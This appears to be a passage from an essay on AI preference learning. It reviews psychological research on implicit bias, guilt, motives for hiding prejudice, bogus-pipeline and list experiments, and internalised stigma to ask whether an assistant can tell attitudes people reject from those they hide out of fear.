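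Another possibility is that people infer their biases from other things they know, as they might guess a friend's. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, a preprint covering eight experiments with 6,794 participants, tested this by creating new attitudes toward unfamiliar targets, presenting information in a way that pushed people's implicit and explicit evaluations in opposite directions. On average, people predicted IAT results that matched their explicit evaluations. Predictions and scores were related (0.35) among people whose two evaluations pointed the same way, but almost unrelated (0.06) among those whose evaluations diverged. *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, a conference paper with 4,448 participants, reports similar results and concludes that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious.

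*Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) provides some evidence on the other side. People's predictions of their own scores on tests of gender stereotypes were more accurate than predictions made by others or based on the typical pattern. So they weren't relying only on common knowledge of what most people's biases are like, though they could still have inferred their scores from what they knew about themselves in particular.

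The philosopher Jules Holroyd makes a similar distinction between introspective awareness, which comes from looking inward, and observational awareness, which comes from noticing what one does. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that Hahn's participants predicted behaviour they had not yet produced, and so could not have observed. But those participants had years of earlier behaviour to draw on, unlike the people in the preprint's experiments, who had only just met the targets.

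Observational awareness should be enough for the self-disavowal test. Judith can reject her coolness without feeling it directly, just as a man can want to stop snoring without ever hearing himself snore. But she does need a chance to see what she does, and some people never get one. Across several studies in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that predicting their reactions to pictures of minority groups made people more willing to acknowledge being racially biased. A system could ask similar questions, though people may acknowledge a bias without rejecting it.

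### Four accounts of what the bias is

Suppose Judith has noticed her bias and rejects it. What she has rejected depends on what an implicit bias is. *What We Can (and Can’t) Infer about Implicit Bias from Debiasing Experiments* (Byrd, 2019) distinguishes nine views. The four accounts discussed below are enough to show how much the choice of view matters for the test.

The simplest view is that a bias is an association in memory, so that one idea calls up another. People respond faster to the word "nurse" after "doctor" than after "bread", but this doesn't show that they want more nurses. Among Black Americans on the IAT website, 34% showed a preference for White people. Kurdi and Banaji suggest that these people have internalised their society's negative attitude towards their own group. If they have internalised only a link between ideas, it would be odd to count it among their wishes.

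On this account, Judith's association distorts the data, like bathroom scales that read two kilos too high, and is not a preference that the test could remove. The system should correct for the distortion even if she has never disavowed anything, because correcting a measurement error doesn't require disavowal.

Experiments on changing implicit attitudes suggest that these attitudes involve more than associations. Buckwalter (2018), in *Implicit attitudes and the ability argument*, describes one in which arguments for using green in a university's logo also improved implicit attitudes towards Heineken, a beer that people associate with green. That looks like an effect of association. But in another experiment, students who carefully considered an argument about the vitamins in vegetables came to have more positive implicit attitudes towards eating them, which looks more like persuasion.

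On Tamar Gendler's account, the bias itself pushes a person to act. She calls it an *alief*, a habitual response to how something appears, which she describes as "associative, automatic and arational". An alief combines a representation, a feeling and an impulse to act. Judith's might be roughly "Newcomer! Awkward! Sit elsewhere!" Unlike an ordinary belief that a newcomer is on the bus, which could go with any feeling and any plan, an alief includes a particular feeling and impulse.

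Gendler separates belief from alief by asking whether new information would change a person's response. Suppose a man runs from a charging bull. He was acting on his beliefs if he would stop wanting to run once he learned that a goring was a painless path to eternal salvation, and on an alief if he would want to run regardless. Similarly, Judith might learn that the woman by the window is the cousin of an old friend, someone she has been hoping to meet, and still find herself drifting to the back of the bus.

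An alief moves people towards some options and away from others, so it is a preference in the thin sense of a disposition to choose, though it is nothing like a judgement that one seat is better. The self-disavowal test therefore has something to remove. Critics object that alief is a hodgepodge of perceptions, feelings and impulses that often occur together but don't form a single kind of state. They also point out that some automatic responses are intelligent, as in jazz improvisation. An AI system designed to discard every automatic response would discard a pianist's taste as well as Judith's coolness. The self-disavowal test would keep the taste, because the pianist doesn't reject it.

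In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy argues that implicit attitudes are neither associations nor beliefs. People will pay more for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but the premium shrinks if the clothes have since been washed. They have no bad associations with laundry, so they seem to infer that washing removes some trace of the celebrity. Yet in another experiment, the label "not poison" bothered people because the "not" failed to register, whereas beliefs are usually sensitive to negation. Levy calls these states "patchy endorsements" because they take part in some inferences and not others. By "endorsement" he means only that the state represents the world as being a certain way, whether or not the person endorses it.

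On Levy's account, the test removes something that resembles an opinion but doesn't respond properly to Judith's reasons. That poor response to reasons also makes her explanations less trustworthy. Levy describes hiring experiments in which people choose a man over a woman and cite his qualifications. When the experimenters give those qualifications to the woman, people still choose the man and cite the ones he now has. If Frank took part, his explanation might be sincere, but a system that learned his hiring criteria from it would learn the wrong ones.

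Frankish's *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* gives the account most troubling for the test. His example is Jo, who sincerely says that Black people are no less trustworthy than White people but consistently behaves as if they were. Her behaviour varies with her goals and other beliefs, as it would if she were acting on a belief. Frankish thinks that all belief may be unconscious, and that people learn what they believe by interpreting themselves as they would interpret someone else. On this account, Jo does believe that Black people are less trustworthy, and her disavowal is honest but mistaken because she interprets herself mainly by what she says.

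The test would then discard something Jo believes. Worse, Frankish suggests that she may make egalitarian statements because she also believes that social norms require them. In that case Jo would resemble Howard more than Judith, except that she has deceived herself as well as the neighbours.

Frankish argues that when Jo considers the evidence and tells herself that race makes no difference to trustworthiness, she commits herself to acting on that view, even if the old belief survives. If she then has to choose between two well-recommended builders, one White and one Black, the belief will incline her towards the White one, and the commitment towards something impartial, such as tossing a coin. Which she follows depends on how much she wants to keep her commitments. Frankish thinks such commitments are what people ordinarily call principles. They are also close to what Watson meant by a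 person's values, so Jo's disavowal can keep its authority even if it describes her beliefs poorly.

An AI helping Jo has a simpler reason not to copy her belief. Jo wants a trustworthy builder. Her belief about race is a factual claim about how to find one, and it is false. Checking the builders' records would serve her better than learning to share her suspicion. So even if the bias is a belief, it isn't a preference, and a system that separates what people want from what they think is true can drop it without giving up anything Jo wants. But the system should look at the evidence first, because someone who disowns her distrust of a particular builder as mere prejudice may have noticed that he never gives written quotes.

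### Glasgow's puzzle

Josh Glasgow thinks many people would blame Judith for her bias even if it isn't really what she wants, and he finds this puzzling. His *What are we responsible for?* starts with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose alienation from his craving seems at least partly to excuse him. Many people are just as alienated from their implicit biases, yet they don't feel excused. The same goes for someone who says something hurtful that he doesn't mean, and for some cases of infidelity and forgetfulness.

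Glasgow's solution is that how much alienation excuses someone depends on what he has done, and particularly on how harmful it is. Biases harm other people, so those who have them remain responsible, while the addict's alienation can reduce his responsibility for taking the drug. This fits some variations on the cases quite well. If the unwilling addict drives to his dealer with a child in the back seat, his hatred of the craving no longer seems much of an excuse. But it also means that Judith is less to blame for changing seats than for turning down a newcomer's job application, even if the same reaction causes both and she rejects that reaction equally in both cases.

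Levy rejects the intuition that creates the puzzle. He argues that people's sense of blame evolved or developed to track beliefs and desires, and that it misfires when the cause is a patchy endorsement. He thinks philosophers should settle on a theory of responsibility first and then apply it mechanically. In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he applies the theory that responsibility requires control, understood as sensitivity to reasons. An employer who picks a man over a better qualified woman because of an implicit bias makes a sexist choice, since he fails to respond to her qualifications. But that same failure shows that he lacked control over the sexism, so on this theory he isn't directly responsible for it.

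Buckwalter thinks this excuses people too easily. He cites a meta-analysis with over 80,000 participants which found that implicit attitudes can change, though the effects were small and may not last. Even if people can't control an attitude, they may be able to control the behaviour it causes. For example, Judith may be unable to avoid briefly feeling uncomfortable when a newcomer sits beside her, but she can stay in her seat.

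The disagreement matters much more for whether Frank is to blame than for whether Judith is, because she has discovered her bias and he hasn't. Levy accepts that once people discover a bias they may acquire an obligation to do something about it, and he recommends measures such as holding orchestra auditions behind a screen.

None of these positions gives an AI that acts for Judith a reason to act on her coolness. Even if she has to answer for the coolness, and it is hers in that sense, it doesn't follow that her assistant should count it, because people have to answer for plenty of things they don't want. Judith may owe her neighbour an apology for cutting him short, but what her assistant should aim at depends on what she stands by. Glasgow's own example of forgetfulness illustrates this. A man who forgets his wife's birthday may be fully to blame for it, but his assistant should still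 put next year's in the calendar.

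## Can experiments tell fear of sanction from self-rejection?

Howard and Judith talk and behave alike, but an assistant should learn his coolness and leave out hers, so it has to find out which of them it is serving. Psychologists who study racial prejudice have had the same difficulty for decades. A White student who says he has nothing against Black people may simply mean it, may be afraid to say anything else, or may mean it and still catch himself flinching.

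### Guilt about falling short

In 1991 the psychologist Patricia Devine and three colleagues published a method that many later studies reused. Fazio and Hilden describe it in *Emotional Reactions to a Seemingly Prejudiced Response*. Participants imagine several situations involving a member of some group, rate how they should and how they would respond in each, and then say how they feel about the match between the two. Judith might imagine a newcomer sitting down next to her and say that she should feel no discomfort but would feel quite a lot. Most participants report a gap in that direction.

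The 1991 study was about attitudes towards gay men. Low-prejudice people felt guilty and self-critical about their gaps, while high-prejudice people felt at most a general discomfort. *Prejudice Toward Blacks* (Zuwerink, 1996) examined the same question for attitudes towards Black people. According to Fazio and Hilden, it found that low-prejudice people felt guiltier the larger their gap was, but the size of the gap made no such difference to high-prejudice people.

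Guilt is useful evidence because people feel it when they break standards they accept. Howard could also report a gap between what he should do and what he would do. He might say that he should greet the newcomers warmly, meaning that any sensible shopkeeper would, and admit that he would be curt. He might be nervous about who had noticed the gap, but he would have nothing to feel guilty about.

Guilt can also outlast the belief behind it, as when people still feel guilty about divorce after they have stopped thinking it wrong. *Explanation and Intergroup Emotion* (Gill and Andreychik, 2007) provides some evidence that guilt about prejudice is more than a leftover from an abandoned belief. People felt more of this guilt if they attributed the low economic status of Black Americans to causes such as historical maltreatment. Their guilt was therefore related to their beliefs about the group,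 as we would expect if they reject their prejudiced reactions for reasons. But this is a correlation, and people who already feel guilty may find such explanations more appealing.

Fazio and Hilden's own experiment comes closer to separating Howard from Judith. They showed 58 White students a television commercial in which a Black man looks into the camera beside text that gives a name, an age and a list of crimes ending in murder. The last lines reveal that the man is the police lieutenant who made the arrest. Everyone in an informal pilot had taken him for the criminal. The viewers therefore all caught themselves making what looked like a prejudiced assumption, rather than being asked to imagine making one.

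Three months earlier, the same students had filled in a questionnaire about two motives for controlling prejudice. Fazio and Hilden call one of them restraint to avoid dispute, which might make someone hesitate to disagree with a Black student in a class discussion. Students who scored high on it felt agitated after the commercial but not guilty. Those who scored high on the other motive, a concern with acting prejudiced, felt both agitated and guilty.

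This is roughly what one would expect if fear of trouble produces nerves and a personal standard produces guilt. But the finding about guilt is weaker than it looks. Some of the statements used to measure concern are about feeling guilty or angry with oneself after a prejudiced thought, so the link is partly built in. Another is "It's important to me that other people not think I'm prejudiced", which Howard could agree with wholeheartedly.

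The students had also taken a test of their automatic reactions, which measured how quickly they judged adjectives as good or bad after seeing a Black or a White face. Those with more positive automatic reactions to Black faces felt guiltier about the commercial. This is a problem for using guilt to detect disavowal, because the people with the least positive reactions have the most to disown. If Judith's reaction is strong, she may feel less guilt than a neighbour who hardly has one, even though she rejects it just as firmly. So although guilt is decent evidence that someone has disowned a reaction, a lack of guilt is poor evidence that they endorse it.

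People also don't divide neatly into those who disown their prejudices and those who don't. Monteith, Devine and Zuwerink, in *Self-Directed Versus Other-Directed Affect as a Consequence of Prejudice-Related Discrepancies*, found that high-prejudice people also had well-internalised standards against some prejudiced responses towards gay men, namely those that are easy to control and widely condemned. Howard may think that the newcomers should leave and still be appalled to hear himself shout it at a child. The self-disavowal test has to treat the opinion and the outburst as separate attitudes, with only the opinion to be learned, so it isn't enough to classify Howard once as an endorser.

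### Two reasons for holding back

Researchers can ask people about their motives instead of inferring them from their feelings. The psychologists E. Ashby Plant and Patricia Devine published two questionnaires for this in 1998. *The Bogus Pipeline and Motivations to Respond Without Prejudice* (Plant, Devine and Brazy, 2003) describes them. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 9. A typical statement about internal motivation is "I attempt to act in nonprejudiced ways because it is personally important to me". One about external motivation is "I try to act nonprejudiced toward Blacks because of pressure from others".

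The two motives, fear of disapproval and a standard of one's own, were nearly independent rather than opposed. Across four samples, the average correlation between the scales was −0.14, so how much someone fears disapproval barely predicts whether she also has a standard of her own. People can have either motive, both, or neither.

Plant and Devine then had people rate how well stereotypes of Black people fit, either anonymously or directly to the experimenter. People with only external motivation endorsed the stereotypes less when they answered to the experimenter than when they answered anonymously. People with high internal motivation gave low ratings in both settings, and people with neither motivation gave fairly high ratings in both.

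The drop in public is what we'd expect from Howard, who adjusts what he says about his view to suit his listener. The low private ratings of people with internal motivation are harder to interpret. These people might have complied with the public norm for so long that they now do it out of habit, even when nobody is listening. Plant and Devine therefore looked at guilt, which habit alone wouldn't explain. People with high internal motivation felt guilty and criticised themselves when they broke their own standards, but people with low internal motivation did not, even after violations of a similar size.

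### The bogus pipeline

For a long time, many psychologists thought the best way to get past polite answers was to convince people that lying was useless. The *bogus pipeline*, introduced in 1971, is a fake lie detector designed to do this. In an experiment that year, White participants attributed more negative traits to Black people when connected to the machine than when not connected. The usual conclusion was that the machine had brought out their true attitudes.

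Plant, Devine and Brazy doubted this, because it assumes that a person has one true attitude and that everything else is pretense. They repeated the experiment with 189 introductory psychology students, 94% of them White, who had filled in the two motivation scales earlier in the semester. They picked students from the top and bottom 30% on each scale to form four groups: internal motivation only, external only, both, and neither. They then randomly assigned each group's members to one of three conditions.

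In the private condition, students filled in a questionnaire alone and dropped it into a box full of other questionnaires. In the public condition, they said their answers aloud to the experimenter. In the pipeline condition, an experimenter in a white lab coat and latex gloves attached electrodes to the student's wrist and said the equipment could detect attitudes by measuring muscle reactions. Two oscilloscopes were running, but neither measured anything. To convince the student that the machine worked, the experimenter asked for some true and some false opinions about topics such as music and cars, and the machine appeared to tell them apart. In fact, the student had answered the same questions on paper a few minutes earlier, and the experimenter had secretly fetched the sheet.

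All the students rated how characteristic 35 traits were of Black people, from −3 to +3. The researchers added up the ratings for 14 stereotypical traits, such as "lazy", "criminal" and "athletic", so scores could run from −42 to +42. Students in the pipeline condition had to predict what the machine would show about them, a small difference in the task that matters a great deal.

Plant and colleagues predicted that students with only external motivation would score lower in public than in private, and probably lower in public than on the pipeline. They expected students with both motives to score low in private but higher on the pipeline, because these students know they sometimes react in ways they don't approve of and would expect the machine to detect it. If so, their pipeline scores should also correlate with guilt. The other two groups were expected to score about the same in every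 condition.

The traditional view of the pipeline, that people generally fake their answers, leads to different predictions. Everyone, or at least everyone with high external motivation, should score higher on the pipeline than in either of the other conditions. And if the low scores in those conditions are only faked, nobody should feel guilty about a high score.

The average scores were as follows.

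| Motivation to avoid prejudice | Private | Public | Bogus pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| External only | 10.21 | 1.79 | 7.67 |
| Both | −2.93 | 2.93 | 5.79 |
| Internal only | 0.53 | −3.69 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 4.44 | 2.21 | 4.44 |

Students with only external motivation behaved as Howard would. They scored more than eight points lower in public than in private, and no higher with the machine than with a sheet of paper and a drop box. This counts against the traditional view, because these students had the most reason to fake their answers and evidently didn't do so once they had privacy.

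Students with both motives, by contrast, had the lowest private score of any group, almost nine points below their score on the pipeline. The test statistic printed for this comparison is too small for the significance level printed next to it, but the means and standard deviations support that level. The result held after the researchers controlled for the students' general attitudes towards Black people, so those attitudes alone didn't explain who changed their answers between conditions.

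Plant and colleagues conclude that private reports show what people personally believe, while pipeline reports show how much bias they know they have. If Judith were connected to the machine, she would expect it to detect her coolness toward the newcomers, so she would admit it. In a private written report, she would say that she thinks well of them. Both answers would be honest, because the first describes how she reacts to the newcomers and the second describes what she believes about them.

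If this is right, the two halves of the self-disavowal test correspond to two comparisons. A difference between public and private answers suggests an attitude that someone hides from other people, and a difference between private and pipeline answers suggests a reaction that someone knows about but doesn't endorse.

The evidence for the second comparison is weaker. It depends on the claim that students with both motives saw their pipeline answers as a personal failure. The support for this is a correlation of 0.50 between score and guilt among 14 people, which narrowly missed significance. Controlling for general discomfort raised it to 0.60, which was significant. The correlations in the other pipeline groups were 0.15 or lower. But among students with both motives who answered in public, the correlation was 0.41, and the sample is too small to distinguish that from 0.50. So the guilt may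 have had little to do with the pipeline.

Each cell had only about 15 students, and averages had to differ by roughly six or seven points to be significantly different, so the study could easily have missed moderate concealment. Three of the four groups scored lower in public than in private, though the difference was significant only in the group with external motivation alone. Students counted as "low" in internal motivation if they were in the bottom 30%, but they still averaged 5.92 on the nine-point scale, which is above its midpoint. The sample may therefore have contained few people who had no standard of their own.

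Each student also took part in only one condition, so nobody's private answer can be compared with the same person's public one. The experiment shows that groups with different motives respond differently to an audience, but not that a given student was hiding anything.

### People with both motives

Judith, who would be embarrassed if the neighbours noticed her coolness, probably has both motives. The test depends on whether she would stand by her coolness once the fear was gone. Students with both motives are the best available check on this, because the private condition removed much of what they had to fear. Their endorsement of stereotypes did not rise in private, and the drop from 2.93 to −2.93 was not significant.

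This suggests that a system shouldn't treat signs of fear as proof that a person secretly endorses what she hides. In the same experiment, people who feared disapproval but had no internal standard had a private score of 10.21. Internal motivation made the difference, so a system that measured only people's worry about disapproval would have grouped Judith with Howard.

Implicit measures would not have separated them either. Plant and colleagues report that in earlier studies, published by Devine and others in 2002, people with only internal motivation showed less implicit bias than people with both motives, and also tended to show less than people with low internal motivation. So Judith and Howard could well get the same implicit score, and the difference between them would be what they think of it.

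Plant and colleagues attribute the difference between the two internally motivated groups to how far each has progressed. People pick up stereotypes early in life and form their own beliefs later, so those with egalitarian beliefs still have to learn to inhibit the older reaction. As they make the standard more fully their own, they feel less pressure from other people and get better at living up to it. On this account, Judith is partway through a process that the group feeling less outside pressure has nearly finished.

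That explanation is plausible, but these comparisons are between different people, not the same people over time. Those with only internal motivation may have had less bias to begin with, and so less reason to worry about what others would see. Only a study that followed people for years could show whether people like Judith eventually lose both the bias and the worry.

### Counting hidden views without identifying anyone

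The bogus pipeline requires a laboratory and deception. Survey researchers more often use *list experiments*, which let people reveal a sensitive fact without anyone knowing that they have. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor 2020) gives an example from a survey after Kenya's 2007 elections. Interviewers read some respondents four harmless statements about the campaign, such as that politicians had put up posters in their area, and asked how many, but not which, were true of them. Other respondents heard the same four plus a fifth, that they had voted for a party or politician because they were given money.

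Since chance decides who hears the longer list, any difference between the average counts should come from the extra statement:

$$\text{share to whom it applies} = \bar{Y}_{\text{five items}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{four items}}$$

The averages were 1.96 and 1.73, so about 23% of voters had let money influence them. That was clearly more than admitted it when asked directly. A similar list about receiving money gave roughly the same figure as the direct question. Apparently, Kenyans were fairly open about taking the money but hid that it had influenced them.

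According to Blair and colleagues, people misreport if they have someone in mind who could learn their answer, prefers a particular one, and could make them suffer for giving another. That someone can be a spouse, the government, or the respondent himself, if the truth would damage his self-image. A list experiment hides answers only from other people, so it can't help someone who won't admit the truth even to himself. This is a strength for the self-disavowal test, because the difference between the direct and list results reflects what people hide from others, not what they hide from themselves.

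The choice of statement matters too. In a list experiment in their town, Howard and Judith would both count "I sometimes feel uneasy around the newcomers", but only Howard would count "The newcomers should not have come here". A researcher could use one list with each statement to estimate how many people have the reaction and how many endorse it, though neither estimate would identify any individual resident.

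Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017 and compared the results with direct questions in 264 of them. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 percentage points on average, which is unsurprising where the wrong answer can draw police attention. The researchers also expected people to understate their prejudice, and were surprised to find very little sign that they did. In nine experiments on racial prejudice, people appeared to admit to about four percentage points more prejudice when asked directly than on a list. The 95% interval, as corrected in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, runs from −2.4 to +9.5, so the true average could be zero. The average differences for religious prejudice and for attitudes towards gay people were close to zero.

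Perhaps Howard is rarer than this report's examples suggest, and most people who deny prejudice in surveys are telling the truth as they see it. But the lists may also fail to give people the protection they are meant to. An average near zero wouldn't rule out concealment either, because, as Blair and colleagues note, people have reason to hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. If shopkeepers understate their dislike and their customers at the bar overstate it, the errors can cancel out in the average.

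The pipeline experiment shows how an average can hide a group like this. Across all students, private scores were 2.35 points higher than public ones, and the difference was not significant. A researcher who had not measured motivation would have concluded that privacy made little difference, and would have missed the eight-point drop among students with only external motivation.

Such a group would be hard to find with list experiments because they are so imprecise. With 2,000 respondents, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision, because only half of them hear the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise to their answers. With 2,000 respondents, it has a good chance of detecting a difference between groups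 in how common a view is only if that difference exceeds 20 points. One better design gives everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on just one of them, which cuts the variance roughly in half.

### Could Howard fake it?

The motivation scales rely on people to describe their own motives, so Howard could get a high internal score by ticking the right boxes. If he doesn't trust the promise of anonymity, he has a strong reason to do so, because saying that fairness is central to who he is makes him look better than saying he fears disapproval. A system that had only his answers could not then distinguish him from Judith.

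The scales are less vulnerable to dishonest answers than this suggests. Plant and colleagues report that neither scale is related to general measures of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Many people also evidently admit to unflattering motives, since the researchers were able to assemble a group with only external motivation, and its private ratings were the highest in the study.

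A reviewer suggested that the internally motivated group might be a mixture of honest people and "effective liars", since people who lie consistently would also end up in it. If so, the group's scores should have been lower and less varied in public than on the pipeline, where the liars would have had to confess. Plant and colleagues found no significant difference in either the level or the spread of scores, and concluded that the explanation was highly unlikely. That seems too confident. The group's public score was about four points lower than its pipeline score, as the reviewer's suggestion implies, and with 15 or so people per condition a handful of liars would be hard to detect. The researchers excluded nine students who admitted to being suspicious, but others may have seen through the machine and kept quiet.

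Other questionnaires have the same weakness. Fazio and Hilden point out that people can score low on a common measure of racism either because they have little or no automatic negative reaction to Black people or because they have one and are motivated to control it. In the second case, the score doesn't show whether they control it out of principle or caution.

### Could Judith be fooling herself?

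A sincere disavowal can also mislead. According to the theory of *aversive racism*, associated with the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, many White people hold egalitarian beliefs but hide their prejudiced responses from themselves, so they are unlikely to notice any gap between the two and won't feel guilty about it. Devine and her colleagues think instead that people are usually aware of the conflict, which is why they report gaps when asked.

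*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) describes a 1979 experiment that shows how someone could hide a prejudice. Participants chose which of two film screens to sit at, with a disabled person sitting in front of one of them. They seemed reluctant to avoid the disabled person when both screens showed the same film, but became comfortable doing so when the films were different, presumably because they could tell others, or themselves, that they preferred the other film.

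Judith might always have a reason to change seats on the bus, such as more sun on the other side or a seat nearer the door. If she believed these reasons, she would have nothing to disavow, and her statement that the newcomers are welcome would be sincere but untested. The experiment can't distinguish this Judith from Howard, who would knowingly use the same reasons as excuses. Showing them both how often their reasons lead them away from a newcomer would help. Someone who had been fooling herself could then reject the pattern, defend it, or come up with another reason, and any of these responses would be more informative than her original statement.

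Monin and Miller's own research suggests that rejecting a prejudice may make people freer to act on it. In an anonymous survey, some Princeton students judged five crude statements about "most women", for example that most women are not really smart. Others judged milder versions about "some women", which are harder to reject. The first group rejected about four of the five statements on average, compared with two and a half for the second.

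The students then imagined running a small cement company and needing someone to negotiate with building contractors. They rated whether the job was better suited to a man or a woman on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral. Men who had just rejected the crude statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had seen the milder ones and 4.6 for men who had seen neither. The statements made no difference among women, which the researchers had not predicted. Among other men who read the statements but were not asked whether they agreed, the crude ones did not have this effect, so the effect seems to depend on having a chance to reject them.

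Monin and Miller think the rejections served as credentials. Once a man had shown that he wasn't sexist, he worried less that preferring a man for the job would make him look sexist. In another of their experiments, credentials made people more willing to express a politically incorrect opinion even when the audience didn't know about the credentials. This suggests that people are trying to convince themselves, as well as others, that they are unprejudiced.

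These results don't show that the men's rejection of the sexist statements was false. A man can think that most women are perfectly intelligent and also think, rightly or wrongly, that building contractors would give a woman a hard time. In that case he endorses his preference for a man and had been holding it back until the credentials made him more willing to express it. But if the preference came from a bias he would reject, his disavowal made that bias more likely to affect his choice. Either way, a system should not infer from someone's general rejection of prejudice that he rejects the preference behind his next choice. It needs evidence of what he thinks of that particular preference.

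### How far the findings travel

Most of these studies used American students, and those in the pipeline experiment came from the extremes of both motivation scales. Students may be unusually familiar with norms against prejudice and ready to feel guilty about breaking them. This is less of a concern for the early findings on guilt than for the later ones, because White adults whose education ranged from grade school to a graduate degree also report responding worse than they should, and those low in prejudice feel guilty about it.

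The age of the data is a harder problem. The work on guilt and on the two motives dates mainly from the 1990s and early 2000s, and it mostly concerns White Americans' attitudes towards Black people, with some on attitudes towards gay men. External motivation depends on what other people will punish, which varies between places, possibly even between offices, and can change within a few years. The link between guilt and a person's own standards seems less likely to depend on the time and place, but that is a guess, and the numbers in the table above shouldn't be assumed to hold in other times and places.

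None of this research deals with someone like Pavel, whose hidden opinion about the summer festival isn't a prejudice. Researchers could easily write statements for him, such as "I clap at the festival because my coworkers expect it". But guilt might be a worse guide in his case, because he may feel guilty about deceiving coworkers he likes without doubting at all that the festival is a waste of money.

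### Disavowals that cost something

Saying that one rejects an attitude takes no effort, so Howard can say it as easily as Judith. Acting on that rejection is harder, but the unwilling addict would pay for a cure, and Judith may be prepared to put some effort into changing.

Suppose a step towards change costs a person $c$ in time, money or inconvenience. Let $v$ be what it is worth to her to be less influenced by the attitude, and $s$ the disapproval that she avoids by being seen to take the step. She has reason to take it if

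$$v + s > c$$

For Howard, $v$ is zero, or negative if he wants to keep his coolness toward newcomers. He may still sign up for a well-publicised course on welcoming them, because $s$ is large for a shopkeeper. If nobody will ever know about a step, $s$ is also zero and he has no reason to take it. Private effort is therefore much better evidence of self-rejection than public effort.

Judith might ask a directory to hide tradespeople's names until she has compared their prices and reviews. The setting takes her a few extra seconds, and nobody else knows about it. Howard would have more reason to avoid it, since he might end up hiring a plumber he would rather have avoided. A step like this separates them well because its drawbacks depend on whether the person wants to keep the attitude.

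Small gestures are less convincing. Monin and Miller describe an experiment in which students who considered themselves unprejudiced saw false readings suggesting that pictures of interracial couples had disturbed them. On their way out, these students gave more money to a Black panhandler than other students did. They were willing to give up spare change to repair their self-image, but a person who feels that the matter is now settled may relax. If Judith sat next to a newcomer every morning for a month, that would be stronger evidence.

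Implicit attitudes are hard to change for long, so the evidence that someone rejects one should be that they try to change it, not that they succeed. Judith could try for a year and still feel reluctant when the bus doors open. A lack of effort does not show that someone endorses an attitude. Judith may have two jobs, or not know what would help, or have decided that being kind to the neighbours matters more than how she feels while doing it.

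## What if the disavowal is itself a product of stigma?

Judith can show that she rejects her coolness by working against it when nobody is watching. Martin, another invented resident of her town, works even harder against his attraction to men. He grew up in a church whose members taught him that such attraction is filthy. He is now forty-five and moved to the town twenty years ago. His parents are dead, and none of his friends there would mind if he were gay. But he still minds, and he prays for the attraction to go away and walks home the long way to avoid a certain bar.

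Nobody will ever know about the detour, so his disavowal is sincere by the same standard as Judith's, and the self-disavowal test treats his attraction like her coolness. If he told an assistant that he was lonely, it would ignore the attraction when working out what he wants, and might suggest that he join a choir or get to know a woman who sings in it. This would reinforce the fear that other people instilled in him as a boy.

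Some real people are in Martin's position. Knobe (2011) describes Mark Pierpont, who began by handing out tracts in gay bars and became an important figure in the evangelical effort to "cure" gay people, while fighting his own desire for men. On one view, Pierpont would betray what is most essential to him if he slept with a man. Knobe finds both this view and its opposite reasonable, and asks how anyone could know which side of Pierpont is his true self.

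### How a sanction becomes a standard

At fifteen, Martin kept quiet because his father would have thrown him out. He thought the rule was unfair. A system applying the test then should have recovered his attraction, just as it should recover Pavel's view of the festival. At forty-five he keeps quiet because he agrees with the rule, so the system should leave the attraction out. His attraction hasn't changed, but the sanction lasted long enough for him to adopt the rule as his own standard, probably gradually.

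If stigma can produce disavowal, fear and self-rejection are harder to separate. Worse, a community can get a desire excluded from what an AI learns by punishing people for it more thoroughly. The system will still learn a desire that people hide only out of fear, but it will drop the desire if the punishment continues until they are ashamed of it.

Plant and her colleagues' idea that people gradually make a standard their own fits Martin uncomfortably well, because the standard need not be a good one. He would score very high on a version of their internal motivation scale with statements such as "I try not to be attracted to men because it is personally important to me".

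Psychologists call Martin's condition *internalised stigma*, which means that members of a stigmatised group come to share their society's low opinion of it. Questionnaires that measure it in gay people commonly ask whether they wish they were heterosexual. Such a wish is a second-order desire, so an AI applying the test could count a "yes" as self-disavowal even though a psychologist could count it as a symptom of stigma.

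Moon and Tobin (2018) draw on a qualitative study of lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and intersex conservative Christians and their allies. They describe shame as a painful emotion in which a person feels exposed as defective and fears that her community will reject her for it. Shame therefore combines fear of others with rejection of oneself, and someone who feels it may be unable to tell which keeps her quiet. Moon and Tobin also found that parents and pastors often instil this shame through sincere expressions of care, which makes it more harmful. The care also makes the sanction harder to identify later. If Martin remembers his pastor weeping with him, he may not think anyone ever threatened him.

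Stigma can also produce the reaction that a person disavows, rather than the disavowal. Gurrola describes an experiment in which people had to "shoot" only armed targets. They were more likely to shoot an armed target if he was Black and more likely to hold fire on an unarmed one if he was White. Black and White participants showed the same level of bias. The researchers concluded that knowing the stereotypes was enough to produce it, since the Black participants were unlikely to be strongly prejudiced against their own group. If a participant rejects the bias, the test gives the right result because the rejection is his own, whereas in Martin's case stigma produced the rejection.

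The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). These are wants that shift, without people noticing, towards what they can have, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from character planning, in which people deliberately try to change what they want. He asks utilitarians why satisfying wants should be the measure of justice if a lack of options has shaped those wants.

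Martin differs from the fox because he still wants the grapes, but his opinion of wanting them has adapted. This is worse for the test than an ordinary adaptive preference, because the test relies on people's opinions of their own desires to correct for distortions in those desires.

Elster suggests one way to tell adaptation from learning. A want that changed only because of a constraint should change back when the constraint is removed, whereas a change that came from experience should last. Martin has lived among tolerant people for twenty years and his disavowal hasn't weakened, so by this criterion he has learned something. But shame from childhood can also outlast the people who instilled it. The criterion is therefore a poor guide to a lifelong disavowal, though it might work for one that someone took up last year to fit in at a new job.

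### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Some philosophers think that a motive a person condemns can be both better than his principles and more truly his. Their standard example is Huckleberry Finn. If they are right, Martin's attraction could have a stronger claim than his conviction.

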